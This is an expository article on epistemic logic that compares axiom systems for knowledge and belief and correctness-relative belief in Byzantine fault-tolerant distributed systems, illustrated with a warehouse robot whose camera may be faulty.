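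The oddity is milder if K stands for what the evidence guarantees. The robot then believes that the shelf is occupied although its reading alone does not guarantee it, and a well-designed robot might report both facts. That caveat is still strange coming from a robot that gives a stuck camera no chance. If belief is probability 1, the robot must assign probability 0 to w3 and w4. Halpern shows in *The Relationship Between Knowledge, Belief and Certainty* that such false certainties can occur only at a set of worlds with probability 0. If every world has positive probability, there are no false certainties and S5 describes certainty completely.

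A second, less obvious problem, noticed by Frans Voorbraak, is that the three remaining premises still yield BKφ → Kφ. Suppose that the robot believes it knows φ but does not know it. By negative introspection it knows that it does not know φ, and by the entailment property it also believes this, which contradicts its belief that it knows φ. So although the robot can have false beliefs about the shelf, it can never falsely believe that it *knows* something about it. This is a serious restriction for anyone modelling faulty machines, who would want to describe robots that mistake a bad reading for knowledge.

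With several agents, a collapse can return even without positive certainty. Something is *commonly believed* if everyone believes it, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on. Bonanno and Nehring (2000), in *Intersubjective Consistency of Knowledge and Belief*, assume S5, KD45, the entailment property and agents that know their own beliefs. They add two conditions, each of which must be common knowledge:

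- an agent believes that something is commonly believed only if it knows that it is;
- whatever is commonly believed is true.

Under these conditions, any gap between one agent's belief and its knowledge leads to what Bonanno and Nehring call disagreement, meaning that the agents commonly believe that they lack common belief in the correctness of one another's beliefs. If we also rule out disagreement, belief becomes identical to knowledge for every agent. Bonanno and Nehring consider the condition that common belief is always true the least plausible. The example of a warehouse supports their view, since a fleet with the same defective camera could share a false belief about a shelf.

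### Giving up negative introspection

Lenzen kept both links and gave up axiom 5, negative introspection, as Philippe Lamarre and Shoham did in 1994 and Robert Stalnaker did later. Halpern notes that Lenzen, Lamarre and Shoham had reasons for this that were independent of the contradiction. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues use S5 but call negative introspection the most debatable of its axioms. According to San, philosophers reject it almost unanimously, including most of those who accept axiom 4.

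A professor who is certain of the wrong seminar day shows why the usual axioms cannot all hold together. She does not know the day, and she is unaware that she doesn't know it. A robot with an unnoticed fault is in the same position.

Stalnaker's system shows how much one can keep without axiom 5. Knowledge satisfies S4. Belief has to be consistent, and both links hold. The agent also knows its own mind: if it believes φ it knows that it does, and if it does not believe φ it knows that too. From these axioms Stalnaker derived an equivalence that defines belief in terms of knowledge:

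Bφ ↔ ¬K¬Kφ

An agent believes φ exactly when, for all it knows, it knows φ. The proof takes a few steps in each direction.

- *Left to right.* Suppose Bφ. Positive certainty gives BKφ. By consistency, the agent does not believe ¬Kφ. By the entailment property, it does not know ¬Kφ either, so ¬K¬Kφ.
- *Right to left.* Suppose the agent did not believe φ. Then it would know that it did not. Since what is known is believed, it could work out that it did not know φ, which gives K¬Kφ. So if ¬K¬Kφ is true, the agent believes φ.

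Lenzen had already proposed the same definition of belief, Bφ ↔ ¬K¬Kφ. Aucher explains the left-to-right direction by noting that nobody can be certain of something while knowing that they do not know it. Under S5 the definition would be useless, because ¬K¬Kφ is then equivalent to Kφ and belief would be the same as knowledge.

Belief in Stalnaker's system satisfies exactly KD45, although the system assumes only one of the KD45 axioms, consistency. The logic of knowledge is slightly stronger than S4. Replacing B by its definition in the consistency axiom gives ¬K¬Kφ → K¬K¬φ, and adding this axiom to S4 gives S4.2. *Stalnaker's Epistemic Logic in Isabelle/HOL* (2024) formalises the logic for several agents in a proof assistant, a program for checking proofs. It describes the logic's knowledge formulas as exactly those of S4.2.

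To turn the shelf model into a model of this system, we only have to delete two R_K arrows, from w1 to w3 and from w1 to w4. The robot at w1 now leaves open only w1, while at w3 and w4 it still leaves open all three worlds. The deletion has these effects:

- At w1 the robot knows that the shelf is occupied.
- At w4 it does not know this, because w4 itself is open. But w1 is also open, and there it does know. So ¬K¬K(occupied) is true and the robot believes that the shelf is occupied.
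- At w3 it has a true belief without knowledge, because it cannot exclude w4.

The R_B arrows are unchanged, so the robot has the same beliefs about the shelf as before. But at w4 it no longer knows that it does not know, and it now believes that it knows. The result at w3 also shows that Stalnaker's knowledge is more than true belief. *Knowledge, Belief, Normality, and Introspection* proves this using a three-world model with a similar structure.

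The drawback is that local states no longer determine knowledge. The robot has the same reading at w1 and w4, yet it knows at one and not at the other. An engineer who wants to establish what the robot knows must first find out whether its camera works, which was the original question. The philosophical accounts that let a robot know through a camera that happens to work have the same feature. In this model, the robot at w1 also knows from a single reading that its camera works, and many people will find this too easy because a stuck camera would have produced the same reading.

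The system is also sensitive to axiom 4, which Williamson rejects for inexact observation. If we drop axiom 4 but keep the rest of Stalnaker's axioms, belief still satisfies KD45. If we instead keep only T, the extra S4.2 axiom and the definition of belief, *Knowledge, Belief, Normality, and Introspection* shows that an agent may believe p and believe q without believing "p and q". In the counterexample, the agent considers possible one world where it knows p and another where it knows q, but none where it knows both. Belief of this kind cannot be certainty, because an agent that is certain of p and certain of q is also certain of "p and q".

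Axiom 5, negative introspection, is also hard to weaken. A weaker version would require only that an agent that does not know something could know that it does not know it, as the robot at w4 could have if a technician had told it. San proved that this principle and an equally weakened axiom 4 together entail both axioms at full strength. Anyone who keeps axiom 4, as Stalnaker provisionally did, and accepts the weakened axiom 5 is therefore committed to the full axiom 5, at least if whatever is actually so counts as possible, since axiom 4 then entails its own weakened form.

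### Restricting "known is believed"

Halpern thinks the argument goes wrong at line 5 of the derivation, which applies the entailment property to ¬Kp, a statement about the robot's own knowledge. When Lenzen defended the property, he considered only *objective* statements, which contain neither K nor B, such as "the shelf is occupied". It is natural to say that someone who knows the shelf is occupied also believes it. It is much less clear what would justify a belief that one does not know something, or whether such beliefs need justifying at all. Halpern therefore keeps Kφ → Bφ only for objective φ.

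This requires a new truth condition for B. A model consists of a set W of worlds compatible with the agent's information and a non-empty subset W′ of worlds that the agent takes seriously. Kφ is true if φ is true throughout W. Bφ is true if φ is true throughout W′ when W is replaced by W′, so any K inside φ quantifies only over W′. The agent therefore believes that there are no possibilities beyond the ones it takes seriously.

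Halpern's example has two worlds, w and w′, and one statement p, which is false at w and true at w′. The set W contains both worlds, and W′ contains only w′. The actual world is w.

1. p is true throughout W′, so Bp is true, and the belief is false.
2. p is false at w, which is in W, so Kp is false at both worlds. K¬Kp is therefore true.
3. To evaluate BKp, we shrink W to {w′}. Now p is true at every world in W, so Kp is true and BKp is true.
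4. By the same calculation, B¬Kp is false.

The agent knows that it does not know p, but does not believe that it does not know p. The step from line 4 to line 5 of the derivation fails, so there is no contradiction. The shelf works the same way, with W = {w1, w3, w4} and W′ = {w1}. Here is what each approach implies about the robot at w4:

| At w4 | Original shelf model | Stalnaker's system | Halpern's restriction |
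|---|---|---|---|
| B(occupied) | true | true | true |
| K(occupied) | false | false | false |
| K¬K(occupied) | true | false | true |
| B¬K(occupied) | true | false | false |
| BK(occupied) | false | true | true |
| Premise that fails | positive certainty | negative introspection | entailment property, for ¬K(occupied) |

Halpern gave a complete set of axioms for this logic and showed that testing whether a formula can be true is no harder than in ordinary propositional logic. This logic is also the only one of the three that keeps S5 while letting the robot mistake its certainty for knowledge. But the robot makes this mistake even at w1, where the camera works, because a single reading of "occupied" never gives it S5 knowledge.

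Aucher finds the restriction "a bit ad hoc at first sight" and would rather give up axiom 5. The complaint has some force, because in most logics a principle that holds for a basic statement p also holds for any statement put in its place, and here it does not. The K inside a belief also ranges over different worlds from the K outside it, so "knows" in "believes that it knows" does not mean quite the same as "knows" outside a belief. A defender can reply that this difference is the robot's mistake, since it takes W′ for the whole of W.

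Voorbraak restricted the entailment property in almost the opposite way. In his logics it holds for statements about the agent's own beliefs but can fail for objective ones. This suits his "objective knowledge", which even a thermostat can have. A device's state may carry information that never reaches its beliefs. For example, a robot whose camera reads "empty" might still believe that a shelf is occupied because it relies on an old stock list. Its local state guarantees that the shelf is empty, so in Voorbraak's sense it knows this while believing the opposite. Halpern's models exclude this robot because they require W′ to lie inside W.

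### One word for two kinds of evidence

Another diagnosis is that the axioms use "knows" in two senses. Bjorndahl and Özgün (2016), in *Logic and Topology for Knowledge, Knowability, and Belief*, argue that Stalnaker's two links are each plausible, but for different notions of knowledge. The entailment property is plausible when knowledge rests on evidence the agent already has. A card player holding three aces knows that the opponent does not have two, and therefore believes it. Positive certainty is plausible when knowledge rests on evidence that is available somewhere, whether or not the agent has it. A responsible agent that is certain of φ should think that φ could be established, but need not think that it has already established φ.

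The framework therefore uses two operators. The first, K, represents what an agent's current evidence entails, and it satisfies S5. The second represents what is *knowable*, where φ is knowable at a world if some piece of evidence that is true at that world entails φ. Positive certainty then becomes the principle that if an agent believes φ, it believes that φ is knowable.

Suppose the shelf has a scale that registers weight exactly when a box is there, and the robot has not consulted it. "Occupied" is now knowable at w1 and w3, but not at w4, where it is false. At w4 the robot considers only w1 possible, so it believes that "occupied" is knowable, and the revised principle holds for that belief. It does not follow that the robot knows anything about the shelf, because its false belief is now about what the scale would show. The entailment property, however, would fail for knowability, because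 at w3 a technician's test could establish that the camera is stuck, but the robot is certain that it works.

This repair is the most attractive one for work on sensors because it separates a reading from a check that someone could still carry out. However, it requires the modeller to specify the possible checks as well as the possible faults. Bjorndahl and Özgün also need two further principles to define belief in terms of knowledge and knowability, so Stalnaker's reduction of belief to knowledge does not carry over automatically.

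### Whether the application should decide

Halpern does not think there is one right notion of knowledge. He would ask whether a model is useful for a class of applications and faithful to how people use the words there. Pacuit (2012), in *Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, similarly holds that the logician's job is to explore the possible definitions and how they are related, without declaring one primary. On this view, S5 suits a designer who wants to know what a log of readings guarantees, while Stalnaker's system may suit a philosopher who wants to describe a person who is wrong without suspecting it.

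An epistemologist can object that if negative introspection is false of knowledge, the S5 operator describes something else, however well it works in distributed computing. This is mostly not a problem for engineers, as long as they don't assume that a conclusion proved for one definition of K holds for another. For example, a proof that a robot knows, in Stalnaker's sense, that the shelf is occupied does not show that its sensor reading rules out an empty shelf.

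A more practical objection is that the application may leave less choice than Halpern suggests. Suppose the robot acts on a reading only if it believes that it *knows* what is on the shelf, and otherwise asks for a second reading. In the original shelf model, BK(occupied) is false at w4, so the robot asks for a second reading. Under Stalnaker's system and Halpern's restriction, it carries its box elsewhere. Only one of these predictions can be right for a given robot, and which one depends on how its software treats an unchecked camera.

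## Belief as knowledge on the assumption that one's sensors work

In the shelf example the robot can still know that a shelf is empty, because a camera stuck at "occupied" never reads "empty". Suppose instead that a broken camera can give either reading. The model then needs two more worlds:

| World | Shelf | Camera | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| w5 | occupied | broken | "empty" |
| w6 | empty | broken | "empty" |

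At w2 the camera works and the shelf is empty, but the robot gets the same reading at w5, where the shelf is occupied. K(empty) is therefore now false at w2. K(occupied) is also false at w1, so the robot cannot know from any reading whether the shelf is empty.

This is a practical problem because of what the computer scientist Yoram Moses calls the Knowledge of Preconditions Principle. If φ is a necessary condition for an agent to perform an action, then the agent must also know φ to perform it, because an agent chooses its actions based on its local state. If the robot puts down its box in a local state that also occurs in front of occupied shelves, it will sometimes put the box on an occupied shelf. A robot that must never do this, and whose camera can fail in either direction, could never put down a box.

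### Faults as false records

Earlier logical studies of faulty systems mostly dealt with agents that crash or lose messages. Such an agent may omit actions, but the actions it takes still follow its *protocol*, the rule that fixes which actions it may take in each local state. A *Byzantine* agent can do anything, including sending false messages and remembering things that never happened. Kuznets (2024) describes in *Communication Modalities* why this is a problem if knowledge guides action. An agent that acts arbitrarily would seem to need inconsistent knowledge, which S5 does not allow.

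Kuznets, Prosperi and colleagues (2019), in *Causality and Epistemic Reasoning in Byzantine Multi-Agent Systems*, solve this by making the environment responsible for every fault. Their framework extends the runs and systems of Fagin and colleagues. The environment keeps a complete history of each run and marks every fault in it. Each agent keeps only a local history of what it perceived, in which a false event looks exactly like a real one. For an agent i, the possibilities include:

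| In the environment's history | What really happens | What agent i records |
|---|---|---|
| E | event E | E |
| fake(i, E) | no such event | E |
| fake(i, A ↦ A′) | i performs action A | A′ |
| fake(i, noop ↦ A′) | i does nothing | A′ |
| fake(i, A ↦ noop) | i performs action A | nothing |

The second row covers the broken camera, which writes "occupied" into the robot's local history when there is no box. The last row covers a robot that drops its box and does not remember doing so. The framework treats malfunctioning agents, which try to follow their protocol and fail, the same way as malicious agents, which only pretend to follow it. In both cases, the environment produces the deviation.

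Agent i is *correct* at a given time if no faulty event has happened to it so far. A single false reading therefore makes a robot faulty for the rest of the run, even if its camera works perfectly afterwards. (Logics that allow for repair need a different definition.)

The truth condition for K stays the same, so knowledge still satisfies S5 and is factive. A robot with a false reading in its history knows that it has the reading, but does not know that the camera saw a box.

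### The brain in a vat

Philosophers have long discussed a brain that is kept alive in a vat, fed false experiences, and unable to discover this from the inside. Kuznets and his colleagues adapted the thought experiment to distributed systems and proved that no agent, correct or faulty, can know that a particular event took place.

The proof for agents without a common clock uses four assumptions, which can all be stated in the framework of Kuznets and colleagues:

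- At least one agent may become faulty during a run.
- The agent in question is *gullible*, meaning that in any round the environment may replace all its real events with any faulty ones.
- Every other agent is *delayable*, meaning that it may miss a round completely without counting as faulty.
- Any finite history that follows the rules round by round can continue as a complete permitted run.

For any run r, time t and gullible agent i, the proof constructs a second run r′ that i cannot tell apart from r at time t.

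1. Start r′ in the same global state as r.
2. In every round up to t, freeze all the other agents, so that they do nothing and nothing happens to them.
3. In the same rounds, remove all of i's real events and actions. For each event in i's local history, insert a fake event that leaves the same record. For each action in the history, insert a fault in which i does nothing but remembers acting.
4. Check that r′ is permitted. The other agents are delayable, so freezing them is allowed and does not make them faulty. Agent i is gullible, so its faults are allowed too. It is the only faulty agent, so the run stays within the limit on their number. No real message arrives without a sender, because all the messages that i remembers receiving are fake. By the fourth assumption, r′ can then continue after t.
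5. At time t, agent i has the same local history in r′ as in r, but nothing in that history took place in r′. So in r, agent i does not know that any of it took place.

The result is the same even if all the agents in r are correct, because the possibility of a fault like the one in r′ is enough to remove the knowledge. Agent i is also faulty in r′, so it cannot know in r that it is correct.

An agent whose sensors may fail still knows what its own history contains and whatever the system's design guarantees in every run. It may also discover a fault of its own. For example, if its history contains an action that its protocol did not allow, there is a fault in either its actions or its memory.

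Gullibility is a strong assumption. The original shelf model does not satisfy it, which is why the robot at w2 could know that the shelf was empty. If an engineer can rule out some kinds of fault, the agent may therefore regain some knowledge. But the agent cannot verify that these faults are impossible, so its knowledge depends on the engineer having ruled them out correctly.

*The Persistence of False Memory: Brain in a Vat Despite Perfect Clocks* (2020) showed that the theorem still holds when agents act in synchronised rounds, even though a good clock might be expected to expose the vat because the proof relies on freezing the other agents without anyone noticing. The paper adds synchrony and other assumptions, such as reliable communication and limits on message delay, to the framework in modular form. The robot can use a clock to count the rounds that have passed, but not to check whether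 the things it remembers from them happened.

### Correctness-relative belief

The remedy is to let agents act on something weaker than knowledge. Kuznets traces the idea to earlier work by Moses. An agent believes φ if it knows that φ is true *provided that it is itself correct*:

Bφ := K(correct → φ)

To compute this for the original four shelf worlds, we define "correct" to be true in exactly the worlds where the camera works. As before, the robot cannot tell w1, w3 and w4 apart.

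| World | correct | correct → occupied | B(occupied) | correct → empty | B(empty) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | true | true | true | false | false |
| w2 | true | false | false | true | true |
| w3 | false | true | true | true | false |
| w4 | false | true | true | true | false |

The conditional "correct → occupied" is true at all three worlds where the camera reads "occupied", though at w4 only because "correct" is false there. B(occupied) is therefore true at all three. The conditional "correct → empty" is false at w1, so B(empty) is false at the same three worlds. At w2 the robot considers only w2 possible and believes that the shelf is empty.

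These are the same beliefs that the robot had when we stipulated its R_B arrows. The definition now produces those arrows, which lead from each world to the worlds with the same reading where the camera works. The modeller no longer has to specify separately which worlds the robot takes seriously, but does have to specify at which worlds the robot is correct.

Adding w5 and w6 to the model removes all the robot's knowledge of the shelf at w2 but none of its beliefs about it. K(empty) is now false there, while B(empty) is still true. The robot cannot tell w2, w5 and w6 apart, but it is correct only at w2, where the shelf is empty.

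A belief of this kind is always true if the agent is correct. The derivation takes three steps:

1. Suppose that Bφ is true, which means K(correct → φ).
2. Knowledge is factive, so "correct → φ" is true.
3. If the agent is in fact correct, φ follows.

The formula correct → (Bφ → φ) is therefore valid. B(correct) is also valid, because it abbreviates K(correct → correct), and every agent knows that tautology. An agent also believes everything it knows, since an agent that knows φ also knows correct → φ. Positive certainty fails, as it did in the original shelf model.

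Belief, unlike knowledge, can now serve as a condition for action. Whether Bφ is true depends only on the agent's local state, so the agent can act on it. When a correct agent does so, φ is true. φ may be false if the agent is faulty, but a faulty agent might have taken the same action anyway, and the specification makes no demands on it. *Agents' Knowledge and Its Limits in Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Distributed Systems* (Fruzsa 2024) analyses a task called Firing Rebels with Relay, whose specification constrains only correct agents. Either all correct agents must eventually perform an action called FIRE or none may, and they may do so only if some correct agent has observed a signal called START.

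Suppose the warehouse robot's rule is to put the box down if B(empty) is true. In the larger model, the robot at w2 follows the rule and succeeds. At w5 it follows the same rule and puts its box on an occupied shelf. The rule is safe only in the sense that no correct robot will ever do this. A specification that exempts faulty agents works best when other agents can make up for the faulty agents' mistakes. If one robot could do serious damage on its own, its designer also needs to limit what a faulty robot can do.

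### What to believe after learning that one is faulty

The definition has the awkward consequence that an agent that knows it is faulty believes everything. Such an agent knows that "correct" is false, so it knows every conditional of the form "if correct, then p", which is all the definition requires for it to believe p.

Suppose the robot has a warning light that comes on only when the camera is stuck, but not every time it is stuck. When the light is on, the robot knows that its camera is stuck. It therefore believes that the shelf is occupied, that it is empty, and that it is both. If the robot has one rule for B(occupied) and another for B(empty), both rules now apply.

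Moses and Shoham had considered variants that avoid this. They treated correctness as one example of a more general idea, first in Shoham and Moses (1989), in *Belief as Defeasible Knowledge*, and then in a longer article with the same title, Moses and Shoham (1993). They opposed the slogan that knowledge is justified true belief and proposed to define belief in terms of knowledge. To believe something is to know it relative to an assumption α, and one can make this precise in several ways:

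| Definition | If the agent does not know that α is false | If it knows that α is false |
|---|---|---|
| B₁φ := K(α → φ) | believes whatever follows from α and its knowledge | believes everything |
| B₂φ := K(α → φ) ∧ (K¬α → Kφ) | the same | believes exactly what it knows |
| B₃φ := K(α → φ) ∧ ¬K¬α | the same | believes nothing |

Kuznets uses definition B₁, with "correct" as α. According to Kuznets, Moses and Shoham axiomatised it with K45 (KD45 without the consistency axiom D) plus the two formulas derived above, correct → (Bφ → φ) and B(correct).

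B₂ restores consistency. When the warning light comes on, the robot gives up its belief about the shelf but still believes that the camera is stuck and that the shelf is either occupied or not occupied, because it knows these things. B₂'s arrows go from each world to the indistinguishable worlds where α is true, or to all the indistinguishable worlds if α is true at none of them. Every world therefore has at least one outgoing arrow, which is the condition for D. B₃ is also consistent, but when the warning light comes on, the robot stops believing even that the shelf is occupied or not occupied. That makes B₃ hard to use in a logic where agents are supposed to believe all tautologies.

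B₁ is good enough for proving that a protocol is correct, because the specification places no requirements on an agent that knows it is faulty. B₂ is better for a real robot, because a robot that learns of its fault no longer has a reason to do two incompatible things at once. A correct robot's beliefs are still always true under B₂, since anything believed in the sense of B₂ is also believed in the sense of B₁.

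B₂ still depends on a sensible choice of α. Suppose the robot also has a scale, and α is "the camera and the scale both work". Once the warning light shows that the camera is stuck, the robot knows that α is false and believes only what it knows. If the scale might also be broken, the robot has to give up the scale's reading too, although it has no evidence against that reading. Making α "the scale works" would keep it. But an agent that could choose α freely could believe anything it liked. If it chose "the shelf is empty" as α, for example, K(α → empty) would be trivially true. The designer therefore has to fix α before the readings come in.

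### Assuming that another agent works

The robot may also have to rely on the correctness of another device. Lomuscio and Sergot, in *Extending interpreted systems with some deontic concepts*, developed a logic for this. They divide each agent's local states into *green* states, which its specification allows, and *red* ones, which it does not. They call the result a deontic interpreted system, after deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. Let g_j mean that agent j is in a green state. Their operator for what agent i knows on the assumption that j works properly is then:

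K_i^j φ := K_i(g_j → φ)

The belief operator satisfies axioms K, 4 and 5 but not T, the axiom that whatever j believes is true. Whether j believes φ depends only on points where j is in a green state. If j is in a red state at the actual point, j can therefore believe φ even though φ is false there.

Unlike in the framework of Kuznets and colleagues, the colour here is part of the local state. An agent can tell its own local states apart, so it always knows whether it is green or red. This does not fit a robot that cannot tell whether its camera is stuck, unless we treat the camera as a separate agent with a working state and a stuck state. The operator then gives the same result as before, which is that at w1, w3 and w4 the robot knows, on the assumption that the camera works, that the shelf is occupied.

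Lomuscio and Sergot distinguish this from knowing that φ is true *whenever* j works. The robot does not know that the shelf is occupied whenever the camera works, because at w2 the camera works and the shelf is empty. It concludes that the shelf is occupied from its reading of "occupied" and the assumption that the camera works. The robot also always knows which conclusions it can draw this way, since K_i^j φ is equivalent to K_i K_i^j φ.

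### A receiver that acknowledges what it never got

In Fagin and colleagues' bit transmission example, a sender repeats a bit until it gets an acknowledgement, and then knows that the receiver has the bit. The sender can know this only if the receiver never sends a false acknowledgement. In *Automatic verification of deontic interpreted systems by model checking via OBDD's*, Raimondi and Lomuscio examined two systems in which the receiver could break its protocol. In the first, it may fail to acknowledge a bit it has received, and in the second, it may send an acknowledgement without having received anything.

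The sender's local states are 0, 1, (0, ack) and (1, ack). The receiver's green states are 0, 1 and ε, where ε means it has not received a bit. Its red states record an earlier fault. In the second system they include (ε, f), in which the receiver has sent an acknowledgement but never received a bit. The channel may lose messages in either direction but never changes a bit.

For a sender S and a receiver R, Raimondi and Lomuscio tested two claims about every reachable state in which S has an acknowledgement.

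| Claim | First system: R may stay silent | Second system: R may acknowledge nothing |
|---|---|---|
| K_S(K_R(bit = 0) ∨ K_R(bit = 1)) | holds | fails |
| K_S^R(K_R(bit = 0) ∨ K_R(bit = 1)) | holds | holds |

The first claim is that the sender knows that the receiver knows the bit. A receiver's failure to acknowledge does not undermine this claim. The sender may wait forever, but any acknowledgement that arrives is genuine.

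Suppose that the sender's state in the second system is (0, ack). The sender cannot rule out that the receiver's state is (ε, f). A receiver in that state does not know the bit, because it could be in the same state if the bit were 1. The sender therefore does not know that the receiver knows the bit, even if the receiver has behaved perfectly.

The second claim covers only cases where the receiver is green. A green receiver acknowledges a bit only after receiving it, so its state must be 0. Since the channel cannot turn a 1 into a 0, a receiver in state 0 knows that the bit is 0. The claim therefore holds at every state where the sender has an acknowledgement, including those where the acknowledgement is false.

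The protocol can still fail, because the sender stops sending after a false acknowledgement and the receiver may never get the bit. It remains true that if the receiver is working properly, it has the bit. To make sure the bit is delivered, the designers would have to add something to the system. Lomuscio and Sergot (2002), in *The bit transmission problem revisited*, used the same logic to study procedures for recovering from such errors and a controller that enforces the protocol.

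Raimondi and Lomuscio checked the claims with a program that searches all reachable states of a system. It took about 0.05 seconds per claim on an ordinary computer of the time. An engineer could use such a program to find out which guarantees would fail under a new kind of fault, if the system is small enough and the engineer can describe the fault.

The receiver in this example never falsely remembers receiving a bit. If it could, then even a correct receiver that had recorded a 0 would not know that the bit was 0, and the second claim would fail too. To repair it, we would replace the receiver's knowledge with correctness-relative belief: the sender knows that *if* the receiver is correct, then the receiver *believes* that the bit is 0 or believes that it is 1. And if the sender might falsely remember an acknowledgement, its own knowledge would have to become belief as well. (Combining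 the two conditionals in this way leads to the operator called hope, which describes what a message conveys when its sender may be faulty.)

### Models built from local states

The models so far start with possible worlds and derive what each agent can tell apart. Another approach, popular in recent theoretical work on distributed computing, starts with the agents' local states and builds the worlds from them. Each local state is a point, or *vertex*, labelled with the agent it belongs to. Local states that can occur together form an edge, a triangle or a higher-dimensional equivalent. The structure is a *simplicial complex*, and its largest pieces, the *facets*, correspond to possible worlds.

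In the shelf example, the second agent is a technician who can see both the shelf and the state of the camera. The robot has two vertices, one for each reading, and the technician has four, one for each world. Each world is an edge from a robot vertex to a technician vertex. The three edges that meet at the robot's vertex for "occupied" are the worlds the robot cannot tell apart when it gets that reading.

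An agent in such a model knows φ if φ is true at every facet that contains its current vertex. The actual facet is always one of them, so knowledge is factive. This suits knowledge but makes belief harder to model, because a mistaken agent must be able to exclude the actual facet from those it considers possible.

Bjorndahl and Sink (2026), in *A Semantics for Belief in Simplicial Complexes*, solve this by giving each agent its own smaller complex of the facets it takes seriously. An agent believes φ if φ is true at every facet of its smaller complex that contains its current vertex. Every vertex of the agent must belong to at least one such facet, which keeps the agent's beliefs consistent. Belief then satisfies KD45, and agents believe what they know. For the robot, the smaller complex would contain only the edges for w1 and w2.

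With correctness-relative belief, the technician can believe that the robot is wrong about the shelf. This needs no extra machinery, because each agent assumes only its own correctness, and the facets where the robot is correct differ from those where the technician is. A single smaller complex for all agents would rule this belief out. Bjorndahl and Sink prove that each agent would then be certain that no other agent had a false belief. Any facet that one agent took seriously would also be one that the others took seriously, so all their beliefs would be true at that facet.

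*Unbelievably Complex* (van Ditmarsch, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) presents a more radical version that uses *directed* simplicial complexes. Each vertex comes with a list of the combinations of local states that its agent considers possible, and a combination may leave some agents out. In one example, triangles X and Y represent two worlds for agents a, b and c. They share the vertices of a and c but have different vertices for b. A statement about b is true at X and false at Y. If a considers only Y possible when the actual world is X, a has a false belief about b.

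An agent can also disregard another agent completely. Suppose that Alice receives contradictory messages from Bob and stops considering any of his local states. Statements about what she believes about Bob are then undefined, while her beliefs about everyone else can still be correct. This is closer to how people treat an unreliable source than B₁, under which an agent that knows of a fault believes everything. The drawback is that the logic has three truth values, and axiom K and even modus ponens, the rule that derives ψ from φ and φ → ψ, hold only under extra conditions. Earlier simplicial models dealt mainly with agents that crash, and van Ditmarsch, Gomes and their colleagues expect this approach to be useful for describing faulty agents.

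### An assumption that the agent cannot check

The obvious objection to correctness-relative belief is that it seems odd to explain an agent's beliefs in terms of a condition that the agent can never verify and that the logic takes as given. The brain-in-a-vat theorem implies that an agent can never know that it is correct.

To believe φ, the agent only has to know the conditional "if I am correct, then φ", and its local state determines whether it knows this. Part of the objection is therefore mistaken, because the agent does not have to find out whether it is correct. The robot at w4 can work out, without knowing whether its camera works, that a working camera would read "occupied" only in front of an occupied shelf. Similarly, a mathematician can prove what follows from an unproven conjecture.

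A formal reply also appears in *A New Hope*, where van Ditmarsch, Fruzsa and Kuznets take the hope operator H as basic and use it to define "correct". Hφ stands for correct → K(correct → φ). If an agent is faulty, Hφ is true for every φ, including a contradiction. If the agent is correct, H of a contradiction would mean that it knows it is faulty, which is impossible because only true things can be known. So an agent is correct exactly when H of a contradiction is false. Defining "correct" this way gives a tidier set of axioms.

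This makes the logic easier to work with, but it does not really answer the objection. The modeller still has to specify the worlds where the agent is correct, now by supplying the arrows for H, because an arrow leaves a world if and only if the agent is correct there. Kuznets points out that correctness cannot be defined in terms of knowledge alone, so the model has to include this information in some form.

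The device's specification defines "correct", and engineers can examine the specification even though the device cannot, so its wording matters. In the shelf model, a working camera is always right. Suppose instead that the specification allows a working camera to misread one shelf in a thousand. The robot then considers possible a world where it is correct, its camera reads "occupied" and the shelf is empty. It no longer knows that if it is correct, the shelf is occupied, so by the definition it does not believe that the shelf is occupied. To restore the belief, the designer has to count each misreading as a fault. The robot is then assuming that this particular reading is right, not just that its camera meets the specification.

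## What a team can learn from members who may be faulty

Teams with faulty members can reach true conclusions by exchanging messages, as long as there is a limit on how many members can be faulty. This is not obvious, because any message may come from a faulty member. A robot that cannot check its own camera can ask other robots about the shelf, but their cameras may be broken too, and a Byzantine robot may send any message, whatever it has seen.

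### What a message tells its receiver

Suppose that robot a sends robot d a message with the content φ, for example "the shelf is occupied". A robot that follows its protocol sends φ only if it believes φ, in the sense of belief relative to its own correctness. Kuznets works out what d can conclude by considering two cases:

- If a is correct, then a believes φ.
- If a is faulty, it may have sent φ whatever it believes, so nothing follows.

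Together they give (correct_a → B_aφ) ∧ (¬correct_a → ⊤), where ⊤ is a statement that is always true. The part about the faulty sender adds nothing, and what remains is the operator called *hope*:

H_aφ := correct_a → B_aφ

Written with K, this is correct_a → K_a(correct_a → φ). The inner "correct_a" is a's assumption about itself. The outer one is there because d does not know whether a is correct.

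Kuznets illustrates the term with someone who meets an acquaintance after a long time and vaguely remembers that the acquaintance's child is called Florian, though it might be Miro. The person asks after Florian anyway, hoping the name is right.

In the shelf example, hope differs from belief only at w3 and w4, where the camera is stuck:

| World | B(occupied) | H(occupied) | B(empty) | H(empty) |
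|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1: works, occupied | true | true | false | false |
| w2: works, empty | false | false | true | true |
| w3: stuck, occupied | true | true | false | true |
| w4: stuck, empty | true | true | false | true |

If d receives "occupied" and concludes only H(occupied), it can rule out only w2. If it receives "empty", it can rule out only w1.

According to Kuznets, Fruzsa gave the first axioms for hope in 2019. They are K, 4 and 5, together with three that mention correctness:

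- correct → (Hφ → φ): whatever a correct agent hopes is true.
- H(correct): every agent hopes that it is correct.
- ¬correct → Hφ: a faulty agent hopes everything.

The last axiom means only that a faulty sender's messages carry no information. It would be absurd as a claim about anyone's state of mind. The later version of the logic, which defines correctness through hope, replaces axiom 5 with φ → H¬H¬φ. This new axiom makes the arrows for hope symmetric. In the shelf example, the only arrows lead from w1 to itself and from w2 to itself, so none leaves w3 or w4.

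The receiver may be faulty too, and may remember a message that nobody sent. *A Sufficient Condition for Gaining Belief in Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Distributed Systems* (Schlögl and Schmid, 2023) therefore proves only that d *believes* H_aφ when its log contains the message. The result also requires φ to be *persistent*, which means that once true it stays true. This excludes "the shelf is occupied", which may become false while the message is on its way, but allows "the shelf was occupied at noon".

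So a single message gives d the belief B_dH_aφ. To act on φ, d needs B_dφ, and it can get this by combining messages.

### The f+1 rule

Let f be the largest number of agents that can be faulty in any run. If f+1 distinct agents report φ, then φ is true. The proof is short:

1. Each of the f+1 agents has reported φ, so H_jφ is true for every agent j among them.
2. At most f agents are faulty, so at least one of the f+1 is correct. Let j be such an agent.
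3. Since H_jφ is true and j is correct, j believes φ.
4. A correct agent's beliefs are true, so φ is true.

The receiver does not need to know which of the agents is correct. But it must have received the messages, as step 1 assumes, so it again gains belief, not knowledge.

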